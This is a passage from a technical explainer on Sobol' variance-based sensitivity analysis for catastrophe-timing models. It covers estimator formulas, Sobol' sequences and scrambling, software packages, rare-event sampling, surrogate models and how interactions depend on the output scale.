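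The problem gets worse as the mean grows. Suppose the analyst reports the calendar year of the catastrophe instead of the number of years until it, which adds 2026 to every horizon. The indices should stay the same, because adding a constant doesn't change any variance. The squared differences also stay the same, because the constant cancels in each one. But the product form now has to compute the same 134.9 by subtracting two numbers of about 4.27 million.

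In the four-row example, A and A_B(g) share only D. The mean product of their outputs is 1,279.0, and subtracting the squared mean of the A and B outputs gives 251.0, so the product form estimates S_D as 2.29. When the outputs are expressed as calendar years, the same 16 runs give an S_D of 63.6, while all four of Jansen's estimates stay the same.

Computing the mean from the same pairs of runs as the products removes this dependence on the starting year. Zhang and Chen describe a widely used version that does this. They warn that it still performs poorly when V_i is small, because the two terms are then nearly equal and subtracting them leaves mostly error (catastrophic cancellation).

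Later formulas put a difference inside the product. Saltelli's version is

S_i ≈ mean of f(B) · [f(A_B(i)) − f(A)] / V,

which uses the same matrices as Jansen's formulas and gives exactly zero for an input with no effect. Owen's version multiplies two differences together, so a constant cancels completely, but it needs 2N(k + 1) runs. Kucherenko and Song tested three improved formulas, including these two, on a sum of four inputs. All three converged much faster than the original for an input with an index of 0.074, and the advantage was smaller for an input with an index of 0.463.

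The product form can also produce errors in total-order indices. One version estimates the numerator of T_i as V minus the mean product of f(A) and f(A_B(i)), plus the squared mean. For an input with no effect, this formula gives a T of −0.29 on the four rows, while Jansen's gives 0.

### The algorithm and the software

The whole calculation takes seven steps:

1. Give each of the k inputs a probability distribution, and choose the base sample size N.
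2. Generate a table of N rows and 2k columns of numbers between 0 and 1, and convert each column to the distribution of its input. The left half is A and the right half is B.
3. For each input i, copy A and replace column i with column i of B, to get A_B(i).
4. Run the model on every row of every matrix, N(k + 2) runs in all, and keep the outputs in order so that the rows still match.
5. Calculate V, the variance of the outputs of A and B together.
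6. For each input, average [f(A) − f(A_B(i))]² over the rows and divide by 2V to get T_i.
7. For each input, average [f(B) − f(A_B(i))]² over the rows, divide by 2V, and subtract the result from 1 to get S_i.

Only step 4 runs the model, so it normally takes nearly all the computing time. The other steps are a few lines of code. The analyst can split the runs across many computers at once, because no run depends on another's result.

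Several free packages estimate the indices, but they don't all use Jansen's formulas for both. OpenTURNS does, and so does the function soboljansen in the R package sensitivity, documented in R-universe's *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Model Outputs and Importance Measures*. The R package sensobol, by Puy and colleagues, has four first-order and eight total-order formulas. It defaults to Saltelli's for S_i and Jansen's for T_i, but users can select Jansen's for both.

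The Python package SALib uses the same combination as sensobol's default. Because Saltelli's formula is sensitive to the mean, SALib first subtracts the average of all the outputs. On the four rows, it would give S_D = 0.16 and S_g = 0.21, along with the same impossible T_D of 1.45. By default, SALib also estimates second-order indices, which nearly doubles the number of runs when there are many inputs.

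SciPy's Python function *sobol_indices* follows Saltelli's 2010 method by default but also accepts a user-supplied formula. Its documentation attributes negative indices to numerical error and recommends a larger sample. In Julia, GlobalSensitivity.jl uses Jansen's formula for the total-order index unless the user chooses another, according to SciML's *Sobol Method*. An analyst who reports indices should name the formula as well as the package, because the same runs can give an S_g of −0.72 or 0.21 depending on the formula.

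## What do low-discrepancy samples add, and how many runs are enough?

Jansen's formulas average squared differences over the rows of a sample, so their accuracy depends on how well the rows cover the possible combinations of inputs. The four-row example failed largely because none of its eight growth rates fell below 0.04. A low-discrepancy sample prevents gaps like this by spacing its points evenly instead of drawing them at random. This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed for a smooth model, but it helps little when the catastrophe is rare, and the analyst then needs other methods.

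### How a Sobol' sequence fills the input space

Discrepancy measures how unevenly a set of points covers a space. It is the largest difference, over all boxes with sides parallel to the axes, between the share of points inside a box and the box's share of the volume. In the four-row example, no points fall in the lowest quarter of the range of g, below 0.04, so the discrepancy is at least 0.25.

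For a single input, the mathematician Johannes van der Corput found a simple way to keep the discrepancy low. His method numbers the rows from 0, writes each number in binary, reverses its digits and puts them after the point. Row 1 becomes 0.1 in binary, which is 1/2. Row 2 is 10 in binary, which becomes 0.01, or 1/4. The first eight values are 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8, and each new value falls in a gap left by earlier ones. Converted to growth rates in the horizon model and sorted, they run from 0.02 to 0.09 in steps of 0.01. Two of the eight are below 0.04, and the interval below 0.04 is a quarter of the range.

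Sobol' extended this idea to many inputs in 1967. A Sobol' sequence multiplies the binary digits of the row number by a table of zeros and ones, with a different table for each column. The tables spread the points evenly across combinations of columns as well as within each column. *On dropping the first Sobol' point* (Owen, 2020) illustrates this with the first 16 points in a square. Each cell of a four-by-four grid contains one point. So does each of 16 equal strips, and each of 16 rectangles measuring one half by one eighth of the square's side, whether they run horizontally or vertically.

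Latin hypercube sampling, a common alternative to Sobol' points, spreads each input's values evenly but combines them across inputs at random. Puy and colleagues make Sobol' points the default in their sensobol package, as the safest choice when a model's behaviour is unknown.

### Why the sample needs 2k columns

Each row of the design needs two independent values of every input, one for A and one for B. For k inputs, a single Sobol' sequence with 2k columns supplies both and spreads the combinations of A's and B's values evenly. If the analyst used the same k columns for both matrices, A and B would be identical and every squared difference would be zero. Two separately randomised k-column samples would avoid this, but would not ensure that the combinations were evenly spread.

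The squared difference for T_i depends on every column of A and column i of B, which makes k + 1 columns. The squared difference for S_i depends on every column of B and every column of A except column i, which makes 2k − 1. With ten inputs, that is 11 columns for T_i and 19 for S_i.

In an additive model the contrast is even greater. The runs compared for T_i share every input except i, so the other inputs' contributions cancel and the difference depends on only two columns. For S_i, the other nine inputs' contributions remain, and squaring the difference multiplies them together in pairs. The total-order average is therefore usually easier to estimate accurately with low-discrepancy points.

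Lo Piano and colleagues point out that the columns of a Sobol' sequence become less even from left to right, so matrix A covers the input space better than matrix B. An analyst who suspects which inputs matter most should put them in the first columns.

### How fast the error falls

The typical error of an average over N random rows is proportional to N^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many rows. This rate doesn't depend on the number of inputs or on how smooth the model is, as long as the averaged quantity has finite variance.

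Evenly spaced samples can estimate an average much more accurately than random ones. In the horizon model, the average of 1/g is 20.118, and estimating it from 16 random growth rates gives a standard error of 2.4. Cutting the range of g into 16 equal slices and drawing one growth rate at random from each reduces the error to about 0.26. The only error left comes from where each value falls within its slice. With N slices, the spread of 1/g inside a slice shrinks roughly as 1/N, and averaging N independent errors divides the result by a further √N, so the error is roughly proportional to N^(−3/2). With 1,024 slices it is about 0.0005, compared with 0.3 for 1,024 random draws.

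Owen (2026), in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, covers the case of more inputs. For unrandomised points, the error is at most the discrepancy times a measure of how much the function varies. The discrepancy of the best sequences eventually falls almost as fast as 1/N, but the usual bound on it contains log(N) raised to a power that grows with the number of columns. With 20 columns and 1,024 rows, log(N)^19/N is about nine trillion, although a discrepancy can never exceed 1. Real errors are far smaller than these bounds. For smooth functions, the error from suitably randomised Sobol' points falls at nearly the N^(−3/2) rate of the slices.

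Owen also tested five engineering functions with six to ten inputs, comparing ten randomised Sobol' samples of 1,024 points each with 10,240 random points. Sobol' points reduced the variance of the estimated average for every function, by factors ranging from 3.4 for a robot arm to about two million for an electrical circuit. Such factors are hard to predict from a model's formula, so the usual approach is to try a few samples and see how much the answers differ.

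Low-discrepancy samples help less when the model's output jumps. Suppose the horizon model has a 30-year deadline, so that its output is 1 if g is at least D/30 and 0 otherwise. The boundary between the two outputs is a diagonal line on a plot of g against D. If 1,024 points fill a 32-by-32 grid, one per cell, the line crosses only about 50 cells, and the remaining cells contribute no error. But with ten inputs, 1,024 cells allow only two slices per input, and the boundary can run through most of the cells, in which case the sample is little better than a random one.

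High-order interactions also reduce the gain from Sobol' points. The error of an average is the sum of the errors for each term in the model's decomposition. A Sobol' sequence covers single columns and many pairs evenly at modest N, but it needs far more rows to cover combinations of ten columns evenly. Owen describes a financial model with 360 inputs on which Sobol' points work well, because inputs acting alone account for about 99.96% of its variance. The number of inputs therefore matters less than how strongly they interact. When high-order interactions dominate, random points can give more accurate indices than Sobol' points.

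### Scrambling, powers of two and the first few points

An unrandomised Sobol' sequence gives the same answer every time, so the analyst cannot see how large the error is. Scrambling solves this by randomising the sequence without losing its even coverage. For each column, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 in half and swaps the halves if a coin toss comes up heads. It then does the same inside each half, each quarter, and so on. *ART-Owen Scrambling* (2023) compares this to shuffling the branches of a tree while keeping each branch together. Because whole intervals move as blocks, boxes that held the right number of points still do. Each point on its own is now uniformly random, and a new set of coin tosses gives a new, independent sample.

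Scrambling also fixes a problem at the start of the sequence, where coordinates repeat across A and B. The first four rows of a standard unscrambled sequence for the horizon model are below, with each value as a fraction of its input's range.

| Row | A: D, g | B: D, g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 3/4 |

In all four rows, g has the same value in A and B. Replacing A's g column with B's therefore leaves the model output unchanged, so these rows give T_g = 0 when the true value is 0.754. The effect is small with 1,024 rows, but it can distort an analysis that uses only a few.

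Analysts used to skip the first points instead, and an older sampler in SALib has a setting for this. Owen showed in 2020 that skipping even one point can make the error much larger. Dropping the first of the 16 points in the square and adding the seventeenth leaves one grid cell empty and puts two points in another. This swap changes the average by 1/N times the difference between two outputs. For a smooth function, that change is much larger than the original error, which is close to N^(−3/2), so the error grows by a factor roughly proportional to √N. Tests on simple functions showed this growth, and skipping also clearly reduced accuracy for a ten-input model of an aircraft wing's weight. The documentation of SALib's current sampler recommends scrambling instead.

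A Sobol' sequence is most even when the sample size N is a power of two, such as 512 or 1,024. Stopping at a round number such as 1,000 leaves some boxes in the input space with too many points, and Owen warns that 1,000 points may well give a less accurate estimate than 512.

### A benchmark of total-order formulas

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of sample. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested eight total-order formulas in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*. Earlier comparisons had used a few standard functions, and their results depended on which functions the researchers chose. Puy and colleagues instead varied the conditions at random over 18,432 simulations, with 3 to 100 inputs, 10 to 1,000 runs, and either random or scrambled Sobol' points. The inputs followed various distributions, some of them skewed.

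They also built the test functions at random. Each input received one of ten simple curves, including a straight line, a wave, a jump and a curve with no effect. Each function added these curves together, along with products of some pairs and triples. Random weights made a few inputs matter much more than the rest.

Each formula's score was the rank correlation between its ranking of the inputs and a reference ranking, where 1 means the two agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The median score was about 0.9 for Jansen's formula and those of Janon and Monod, Razavi and Gupta, and Azzini and Rosati. It was about 0.35 for the formulas of Homma and Saltelli, Saltelli and colleagues (2008), and Glen and Isaacs, and about 0.2 for a formula based on Owen's work. The last four formulas can produce negative indices, and in some simulations they reversed much of the ranking.

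Jansen's formula reached about 0.9 with only 2 to 20 runs per input, and its rankings were almost perfect once it had 40 to 60 runs per input, or 400 to 600 runs in total for ten inputs. Skewed inputs noticeably lowered its accuracy, and the choice of input distribution explained about 15% of the variation in its performance. This is a concern for catastrophe models, where plausible values of one input can differ by several orders of magnitude. Seven of the eight formulas, including Jansen's, estimated index values more accurately with Sobol' points than with random ones.

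The reference rankings were estimates, because no formula gave the true indices of these random functions. Puy and colleagues calculated the reference values with Jansen's formula on larger samples of 2,048 rows. If Jansen's formula converges slowly for some functions, its small-sample and large-sample results could share an error, which the benchmark would count as agreement. The inputs also stayed between 0 and 1, and none of the curves had the very long tails that dates of catastrophe can have. The benchmark covered only total-order formulas, so it provides no evidence about Jansen's formula for S_i.

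### How to judge an estimate

The bootstrap puts error bars on the indices without running the model again. The analyst draws N rows at random from the existing sample, allowing repeats and keeping each row's outputs from A, B and every A_B(i) together, then recalculates the indices. Repeating this many times gives a spread of estimates. *Dominant ionic currents in rabbit ventricular action potential dynamics* (2025), a study of heart cells, uses 1,000 such resamples to calculate 95% intervals for indices from Jansen's estimator. SciPy has a built-in function for this bootstrap. OpenTURNS also offers intervals based on a large-sample approximation.

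The intervals can be wide even with a fairly large sample. An example in SALib's guide, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, splits a test function's three inputs into two groups and uses N = 1,024. The first-order and total-order estimates range from 0.31 to 0.67, with margins of ±0.06 to ±0.08. The estimated interaction between the groups is 0.24 ± 0.12.

A bootstrap can only reuse existing runs. In the four-row example, resampling could never produce a growth rate below 0.04, so the interval would not reflect values missing from the sample. The bootstrap also treats rows as independent, which ignores the even spacing of a Sobol' sample, so the intervals are often wider than necessary.

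Repeated scramblings avoid the second problem. The analyst scrambles the sequence R times, each time running the whole design and calculating every index. The standard error of an index's average is the standard deviation of its R estimates divided by √R. Owen suggests ten scramblings as a reasonable default, and reports a large test by L'Ecuyer and colleagues of confidence intervals for ordinary averages. Intervals based on Student's t distribution, a standard method for small samples, fell clearly short of their stated coverage in only 3 of 2,400 cases, all with five scramblings.

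Each scrambling requires a full set of runs. If the total number of runs is fixed, more scramblings mean fewer rows in each, which loses some of the benefit of even spacing. *Confidence intervals for empirical convergence rates of randomised quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) uses only five scramblings, each with about a million points, to estimate sums of first-order indices for financial models. It also suggests testing the code on an additive function, whose first-order indices must sum to 1, before trusting it on a real model.

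Another test is to increase N and see whether the indices stabilise. The first 1,024 points of a Sobol' sequence include the first 512, so doubling N keeps all the earlier runs. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) describes an automatic version for averages, which uses about 15 randomisations and doubles the sample until the interval is narrow enough. The sensobol package has functions for checking convergence and adding a dummy input, according to *API for sensobol* (2024).

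A dummy input is one that the model ignores, so its true indices are both zero. Any nonzero estimate is therefore error, and its size shows roughly how large another index must be to stand out from the noise. With Jansen's formulas, only the first-order estimate is informative, because a dummy's estimated T is always exactly zero. The check needs no extra model runs, because f(A_B(dummy)) equals f(A) and the analyst can calculate S from the existing runs of A and B. The −0.47 in the four-row example was a clear warning that the other first-order estimates could be unreliable.

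### Rankings settle before values do

An analyst who only wants to know which input matters most may need far fewer runs than one who wants accurate indices. In the horizon model, the true gap between T_g and T_D is 0.45. With 64 random rows, or 256 runs, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.17, treating the output variance V as known, so the ranking will nearly always be correct. An error in V wouldn't change the ranking, because both indices are divided by the same estimate of V.

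The standard error of T_g is also about 0.17 with 64 rows, so an estimate of 0.6 or 0.9 would be unsurprising. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take about 18,000 random rows, or 73,000 runs. Sobol' points should need fewer, because H is smooth over these ranges.

In the benchmark, too, Razavi and Gupta's formula was among the best at ranking inputs but among the worst at estimating their indices. Puy and colleagues suggest that it overestimates all the indices at small sample sizes, which leaves their order intact. But two inputs with nearly equal indices may keep changing places in the ranking long after the estimates are accurate enough for any practical purpose. Formulas scored better in the benchmark when the score gave more weight to the top of the ranking.

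How many runs are enough depends on what the analyst wants to conclude. An analyst choosing which input to study first can stop once the top input's lead is clearly larger than its error bar. If the goal is to fix inputs because their T_i is small, the upper ends of the error bars on T_i must be small too.

### When only one run in a thousand ends in catastrophe

Suppose the output is yes or no, and one run in 1,000 ends in catastrophe. With N = 1,024, each matrix contains about one catastrophe on average, and 36% of random matrices contain none. If neither A nor B contains one, which happens about 13% of the time, the estimated variance is zero and the indices are undefined.

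Even with the correct variance, the estimates would be very coarse. The squared difference between two paired runs is 1 if exactly one of them is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The variance is 0.001 × 0.999, so each pair that differs adds 1/(2 × 1,024 × 0.000999), or 0.49, to the estimate of T_i. The estimate can therefore only be 0, 0.49, 0.98 and so on.

*Variance based sensitivity analysis for Monte Carlo and importance sampling reliability assessment* (Menz, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule for how many random runs are needed to estimate the probability itself. Estimating a probability of 10^(−n) with a typical error of 10% takes about 10^(n+2) runs, so a probability of one in 1,000 takes about 100,000 runs. If every matrix needs that many rows, an analysis of ten inputs takes 1.2 million runs.

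The bootstrap fails here too. If a sample contains no catastrophes, neither does any resample, so the interval for the probability has zero width. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) studies intervals for averages of outputs between 0 and 1 that keep their stated confidence at any sample size, though they don't increase the number of catastrophes available to analyse.

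In importance sampling, the analyst draws the inputs from a new distribution that makes catastrophes more common, then weights each run to correct for the change. The weight is the probability density of the inputs under the original distribution divided by their density under the new one.

For example, a catastrophe within 10.6 years has a probability of 0.00106 in the horizon model, because it requires a near threshold and very fast growth. Instead of sampling the full ranges, we can draw D from 1 to 1.1 and g from 0.09 to 0.10. Under the original distributions, a run would fall in this box with probability 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.00625, so each run gets that weight. About 17% of the runs in the box are catastrophes, which gives 0.17 × 0.00625 = 0.00106, matching the original probability. A sample of 1,024 runs now contains about 174 catastrophes instead of one, and the relative error of the estimated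 probability falls from 96% to 7%.

For a yes-or-no output, half the mean squared difference between the runs from A and A_B(i) is the probability that the run from A is a catastrophe and the run from A_B(i) is not. To estimate an index, the analyst can draw A from the small box but has to draw column i of B from its full range, because most of the values that would avert the catastrophe lie outside the box.

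The estimate will be too low if the box leaves out part of the catastrophe region. If the box stopped at D = 1.03 instead of 1.1, the estimated probability would be 0.0008, a quarter below the correct value, and the runs would not reveal the error. In a model with many inputs, the analyst often doesn't know in advance which combinations are dangerous. A new distribution that covers the whole range avoids this problem, but if it makes some dangerous combinations too unlikely, a few runs with huge weights can dominate the result.

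### Replacing the model with a faster one

If each run takes hours, even a few thousand may be too many. The analyst can instead run the model a few hundred times, fit a simpler substitute model to the results, and calculate the indices from the substitute.

One common type is a polynomial made of uncorrelated terms. Each term's variance follows directly from its coefficient, so the analyst can add up the variances of the terms that belong to each index without further sampling. *Influence of passenger head-position uncertainty on infection risk predictions* (2026) uses this method to study how passengers' head positions affect their estimated infection risk.

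Another type is a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty at every point. This is useful for rare events, where the analyst mainly needs to know whether each point is safe or catastrophic. One established method that Menz and colleagues describe divides the predicted distance from the boundary between safety and catastrophe by the uncertainty of the prediction, then runs the original model at the point where this ratio is lowest. It repeats this until the ratio is at least 2 everywhere in the sample, so that the chance of misclassifying any one point is at most 2.3%.

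An estimate from a substitute model has error from both the imperfect substitute and the finite sample. Menz and colleagues use variance-based sensitivity indices to measure how much each source contributes to the uncertainty of the estimated probability. Their algorithm then reduces the larger source of error, either by running the original model again to improve the substitute or by adding points to the sample. They note that earlier methods often wasted runs improving the substitute when most of the error came from the sample. For very rare events, they combine their approach with importance sampling.

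Error bars that reflect only the finite sample can be badly misleading. One deliberately crude substitute for the horizon model is the best-fitting polynomial with a constant and terms in D, g and D × g. It gives S_D = 0.28 and S_g = 0.67, close to the true 0.25 and 0.70. But for the nearest threshold and fastest growth, it predicts a horizon of 4.6 years instead of 10. It also gives a 4.6% chance of catastrophe within 10.6 years, 43 times the true probability. A larger sample from the substitute would narrow the error bar around that probability without correcting it. The analyst has to check the substitute against new runs of the original model, particularly near the catastrophe boundary.

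## Why do interactions matter so much in catastrophe models?

In the horizon model, the interaction between D and g accounts for only 6% of the variance. Many catastrophe models have much larger interactions because they multiply a chain of uncertain probabilities, require several conditions to hold at once, or report the earliest of several dates. Exact formulas show how each rule creates interactions, which can account for more than 90% of the variance. The size of the interactions also depends on the scale used to measure the output, so the same model can have large interactions on one scale and none on another.

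### Products of uncertain probabilities

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each step is either 0.1 or 0.5. Raising the first probability from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 0.04 to the probability of catastrophe if the second probability is 0.1, but 0.20 if it is 0.5. The effect of each input is proportional to the value of the other, so the two interact.

Suppose the output is the product of any number of independent inputs. Let c_i be the coefficient of variation of input i, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. Let μ be the product of all the means and P the product of all the (1 + c_i²). The mean square of input i is its squared mean times (1 + c_i²), so the output has mean square μ²P and variance μ²(P − 1).

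If we learn input i, the expected output is μ times the input's value divided by its mean. This has variance μ²c_i², so

S_i = c_i² / (P − 1).

If we instead learn every other input, the remaining variance is the variance of input i times the squares of all the others. Its average is μ²c_i² · P/(1 + c_i²), so

T_i = c_i² · P / [(1 + c_i²)(P − 1)].

Owen, Dick and Chen (2013) reach the same variance terms in *Higher order Sobol' indices* by expanding the product, and conclude that the inputs' importance depends on their coefficients of variation, not their size. A probability of around one in a million is as important as one of around a tenth if both are equally uncertain in proportion to their means.

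With six inputs and c = 0.3, each input has an S of 0.13 and a T of 0.20. When c = 1, S falls to 0.016 and T rises to 0.51. The table shows how much of the variance comes from inputs acting alone, in pairs, and in larger groups.

| Inputs acting together | Share of variance, c = 0.3 | Share of variance, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.317 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.238 |
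| 5 or 6 | less than 0.001 | 0.111 |

A coefficient of variation of 1 is not extreme. For a lognormal input, one whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, the top of the central 90% range is about 2.6 times the bottom when c = 0.3 and about 15 times the bottom when c = 1. When the top is 100 times the bottom, c is about 2.5, and six such inputs each have an S of 0.00005 and a T of 0.86. The two estimates of the risk from gain-of-function research described earlier differed by far more than a factor of 100.

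Dividing the formula for T_i by the formula for S_i gives the product of (1 + c_j²) over all the other inputs. An input's interactions therefore grow relative to its individual effect as the other inputs become more uncertain. In the horizon model, which multiplies D by 1/g, the squared coefficient of variation of 1/g is 0.235, so T_D is 1.235 times S_D.

The mean dimension, the sum of the T_i, is 1.23 for the six inputs with c = 0.3 and 3.05 for those with c = 1. Models with many inputs don't always have such strong interactions. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) reports mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0 just before the final step of a neural network that recognises digits from 784 pixels. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) reports a mean dimension of 1.09 for a climate-economy model by William Nordhaus.

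Products can also make the indices harder to estimate. In the standard design, each run from matrix A is used in the squared difference for every input, so one extreme output can raise all the estimates of T_i together. Hoyt and Owen found that when the factors have heavy tails, the mean dimension can be estimated more efficiently with separate runs for each input, even though this takes about twice as many runs.

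### When several conditions must all hold

Now suppose the output of each run is yes or no, and a catastrophe requires several independent conditions, each depending on a different input. For example, a pathogen's transmissibility may have to exceed one threshold and its fatality rate another. If condition i is met with probability q_i, then all of them are met with probability p, the product of the q_i.

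This is also a product, because multiplying a 1 or 0 for each condition gives 1 only if all are met. A quantity that is 1 with probability q_i and 0 otherwise has mean q_i and variance q_i(1 − q_i), so c_i² = (1 − q_i)/q_i. Then 1 + c_i² = 1/q_i and P = 1/p, and the product formulas become

S_i = p(1 − q_i) / [q_i(1 − p)]

T_i = (1 − q_i) / (1 − p).

If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability 0.1, its probability p is 0.001. Each input has a first-order index S of 0.009 and a total index T of 0.90. Learning that one condition is met raises the probability of catastrophe only from 0.001 to 0.01, which leaves the outcome very uncertain. But if the other two conditions are known to be met, the third decides the outcome. The other two are both met in only 1% of cases, but those cases account for 90% of the variance, because in all other cases the catastrophe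 is already ruled out. The three-way interaction alone accounts for 73% of the variance.

The rarest condition is the most important. Suppose one condition has probability 0.01 and two others have probability 0.5. The rare one has an S of 0.25 and a T of 0.99, while each of the others has an S of 0.0025 and a T of 0.50. Owen and colleagues find the same ordering for functions that are 1 inside a small box and 0 elsewhere.

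Interactions matter much less in a rare catastrophe if any one of the conditions is enough to cause it. Engineers call this a series system, as opposed to a parallel system, in which every component must fail. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) derives approximate indices for both types and for combinations of them. A series system is safe only if no condition is met, so the formulas above apply with q_i replaced by 1 − q_i and p by the probability of safety. For example, three independent routes to catastrophe with a combined probability of 0.001 have an S of 0.333 each. Interactions account for only 0.03% of the variance, compared with 97% when all three conditions must be met and the overall probability is the same.

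### The earliest of several dates

A model of several threats may calculate a separate horizon for each and report the earliest. If threat A arrives in year 50 and threat B in year 20, delaying A to year 90 changes nothing. If B arrives in year 95 instead, the same delay to A moves the earliest date by 40 years. So the effect of changing one horizon depends on all the others.

Suppose there are d threats, and their horizons are independent and uniform over the same range. We can measure time so that the range runs from 0 to 1, because changing the units doesn't change the indices. If one horizon is x, the earliest date is later than t with probability (1 − t)^(d−1) for any t below x, and zero after that. Integrating from 0 to x gives the conditional mean,

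[1 − (1 − x)^d] / d.

The variance of this over x is 1/[(2d + 1)(d + 1)²]. The variance of the earliest date is d/[(d + 1)²(d + 2)], and dividing the first by the second gives

S_i = (d + 2) / [d(2d + 1)].

For the total-order index, we can use a result from Liu and Owen (2006), *Estimating mean dimensionality of analysis of variance decompositions*, who found that the minimum of d such variables has a mean dimension of 2(d + 1)/(d + 3). Because all the threats are alike, each has an equal share of this sum:

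T_i = 2(d + 1) / [d(d + 3)].

With two threats, S is 0.4 and T is 0.6. With 23, the number of threats in Apocalypse Clock, S is about 0.023 and T about 0.080, and interactions account for about 47% of the variance. That share approaches one half as the number of threats grows, so taking the earliest date produces weaker interactions than multiplying very uncertain inputs. The indices are the same if a model takes the latest date instead, as it would if every threshold had to be crossed, because reversing time turns one problem into the other.

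Real threats have different ranges, and those that tend to come early matter most. If one threat's horizon is uniform from 0 to 100 years and another's is uniform from 100 to 200, the two are equally uncertain, but both indices of the second are zero because it never sets the earliest date.

### What a cascade adds

In a cascade, one event makes another more likely or brings it forward. For example, a war might cut funding for disease surveillance, making a pandemic harder to stop. A model needs an extra input for the strength of this link, and that input affects the result only in runs where the first event happens.

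Suppose a catastrophe can happen directly, with probability 0.01, or through a cascade, which needs a trigger and a link that each occur with probability 0.1. Both routes have a probability of 0.01, but their indices differ:

| Input | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.497 | 0.503 |
| Trigger | 0.045 | 0.457 |
| Link | 0.045 | 0.457 |

The direct route's first-order index is eleven times that of the trigger or the link, but the total-order indices of all three are nearly equal. Most of the difference between the two indices comes from the interaction between the trigger and the link, which accounts for 41% of the variance.

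A cascade can also affect timing. A threat with D = 3 and g = 0.06 would reach its threshold in 50 years. If another event doubles its growth rate in year 20, the threat has already covered 1.2 of the distance and covers the other 1.8 at a rate of 0.12, reaching the threshold in year 35. If the event happens in year 60, the threat has already crossed its threshold and the doubling has no effect. The size of the increase therefore interacts with D, g and every input that determines the date of the other event.

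### Interactions depend on the output scale

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so taking logarithms removes all the interactions from a product. In the horizon model,

ln H = ln D − ln g.

The variance of ln D is 0.095 and that of ln g is 0.191, so S_D = T_D = 0.33 and S_g = T_g = 0.67. The model and its inputs are the same as before, and only the output scale has changed. Turning H into a yes-or-no answer has the opposite effect, especially when the deadline is short:

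| Output | S_D | S_g | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln H | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| H in years | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Catastrophe within 30 years? | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Catastrophe within 10.6 years? | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

With the shortest deadline, D also becomes more influential than g. A catastrophe within 10.6 years requires D to be in the lowest 3% of its range and g in the highest 7%, so the requirement on D is rarer.

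Since ln H has no interactions, the deadline must create all of them. Owen and colleagues note that asking whether a sum exceeds a threshold can create interactions of every order. They also note that recoding the two answers with different numbers doesn't remove the interactions. Any recoding only shifts and stretches the output, which leaves the indices unchanged.

The jump in the output matters more as inputs are added. Hoyt and Owen (2019), in *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions*, study functions of a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs. The mean dimension of such a function can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs if the function jumps and many inputs contribute to the sum, but it stays bounded if the function has no jumps and its slope is limited.

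An example from Plischke (2013), *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, shows how much taking a logarithm can change Sobol indices. The output is the exponential of X₁ + 2X₂, with both inputs standard normal. The first-order indices for X₁ and X₂ are 0.012 and 0.364, and the total-order indices are 0.64 and 0.99. After taking the logarithm of the output, the first-order and total-order indices are both 0.2 for X₁ and both 0.8 for X₂. Estimates converged for the logarithm but not for the original output. However, the converged values describe the logarithm of the output, and Plischke warns that they do not readily translate back to the original scale. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014) raise the same problem of interpretation in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*.

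Taking logarithms can even reverse the ranking of the inputs. For example, a model might multiply a probability that is uniform from 0 to 1 by a lognormal factor with c² = 0.5. The probability has a c² of 1/3, so its S is 0.33 and the lognormal factor's is 0.50. On the logarithmic scale, the indices are 0.71 for the probability and 0.29 for the factor. The ranking reverses because logarithms spread out values near zero. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 are almost the same on the original scale, but as far apart as 0.1 and 1 on the logarithmic one.

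Such a reversal is less likely when the output varies less. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015) analyses how long groundwater remains in layers of rock and predicts that the important inputs will be similar on both scales. The standard deviation of that output is about 47% of its mean, compared with about 12 times the mean in Plischke's example.

The right scale depends on the question. Expected deaths depend on the probability itself, so a rise from 1% to 2% adds ten times as many expected deaths as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. The two rises are equal on a logarithmic scale, which is suited to finding which inputs explain disagreements over orders of magnitude. However, a logarithmic scale can't represent a run with a probability of exactly zero.

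Plischke also describes measures that don't change when the outputs are rescaled in a way that preserves their order. One is half the average area between the output's density curves before and after learning an input's value. However, this measure doesn't divide the variance into individual effects and interactions.

### Reading the gap between T_i and S_i

The gap T_i − S_i is the share of the variance that comes from interactions involving input i. Adding up the gaps counts each interaction once for every input in it, so the total share due to interactions is instead 1 minus the sum of the S_i. For the three conditions, each with probability 0.1, the gaps add up to 2.68, but interactions account for 0.97 of the variance.

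The gap between T_i and S_i does not show which other inputs an input interacts with. If four independent inputs have mean zero and equal variance, the models X₁X₂ + X₃X₄ and X₁X₃ + X₂X₄ both give every input an S_i of 0 and a T_i of 0.5, although the inputs interact in different pairs. Lo Piano and colleagues note that S_i and T_i do not show the order of the interactions either.

First-order (S) and total (T) indices are sometimes enough to show which inputs interact. In a three-input example from *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025), two inputs each have an S below 0.005 and a T above 0.99, while the third has a T of only 0.003. The first two must therefore interact with each other, as their second-order index confirms.

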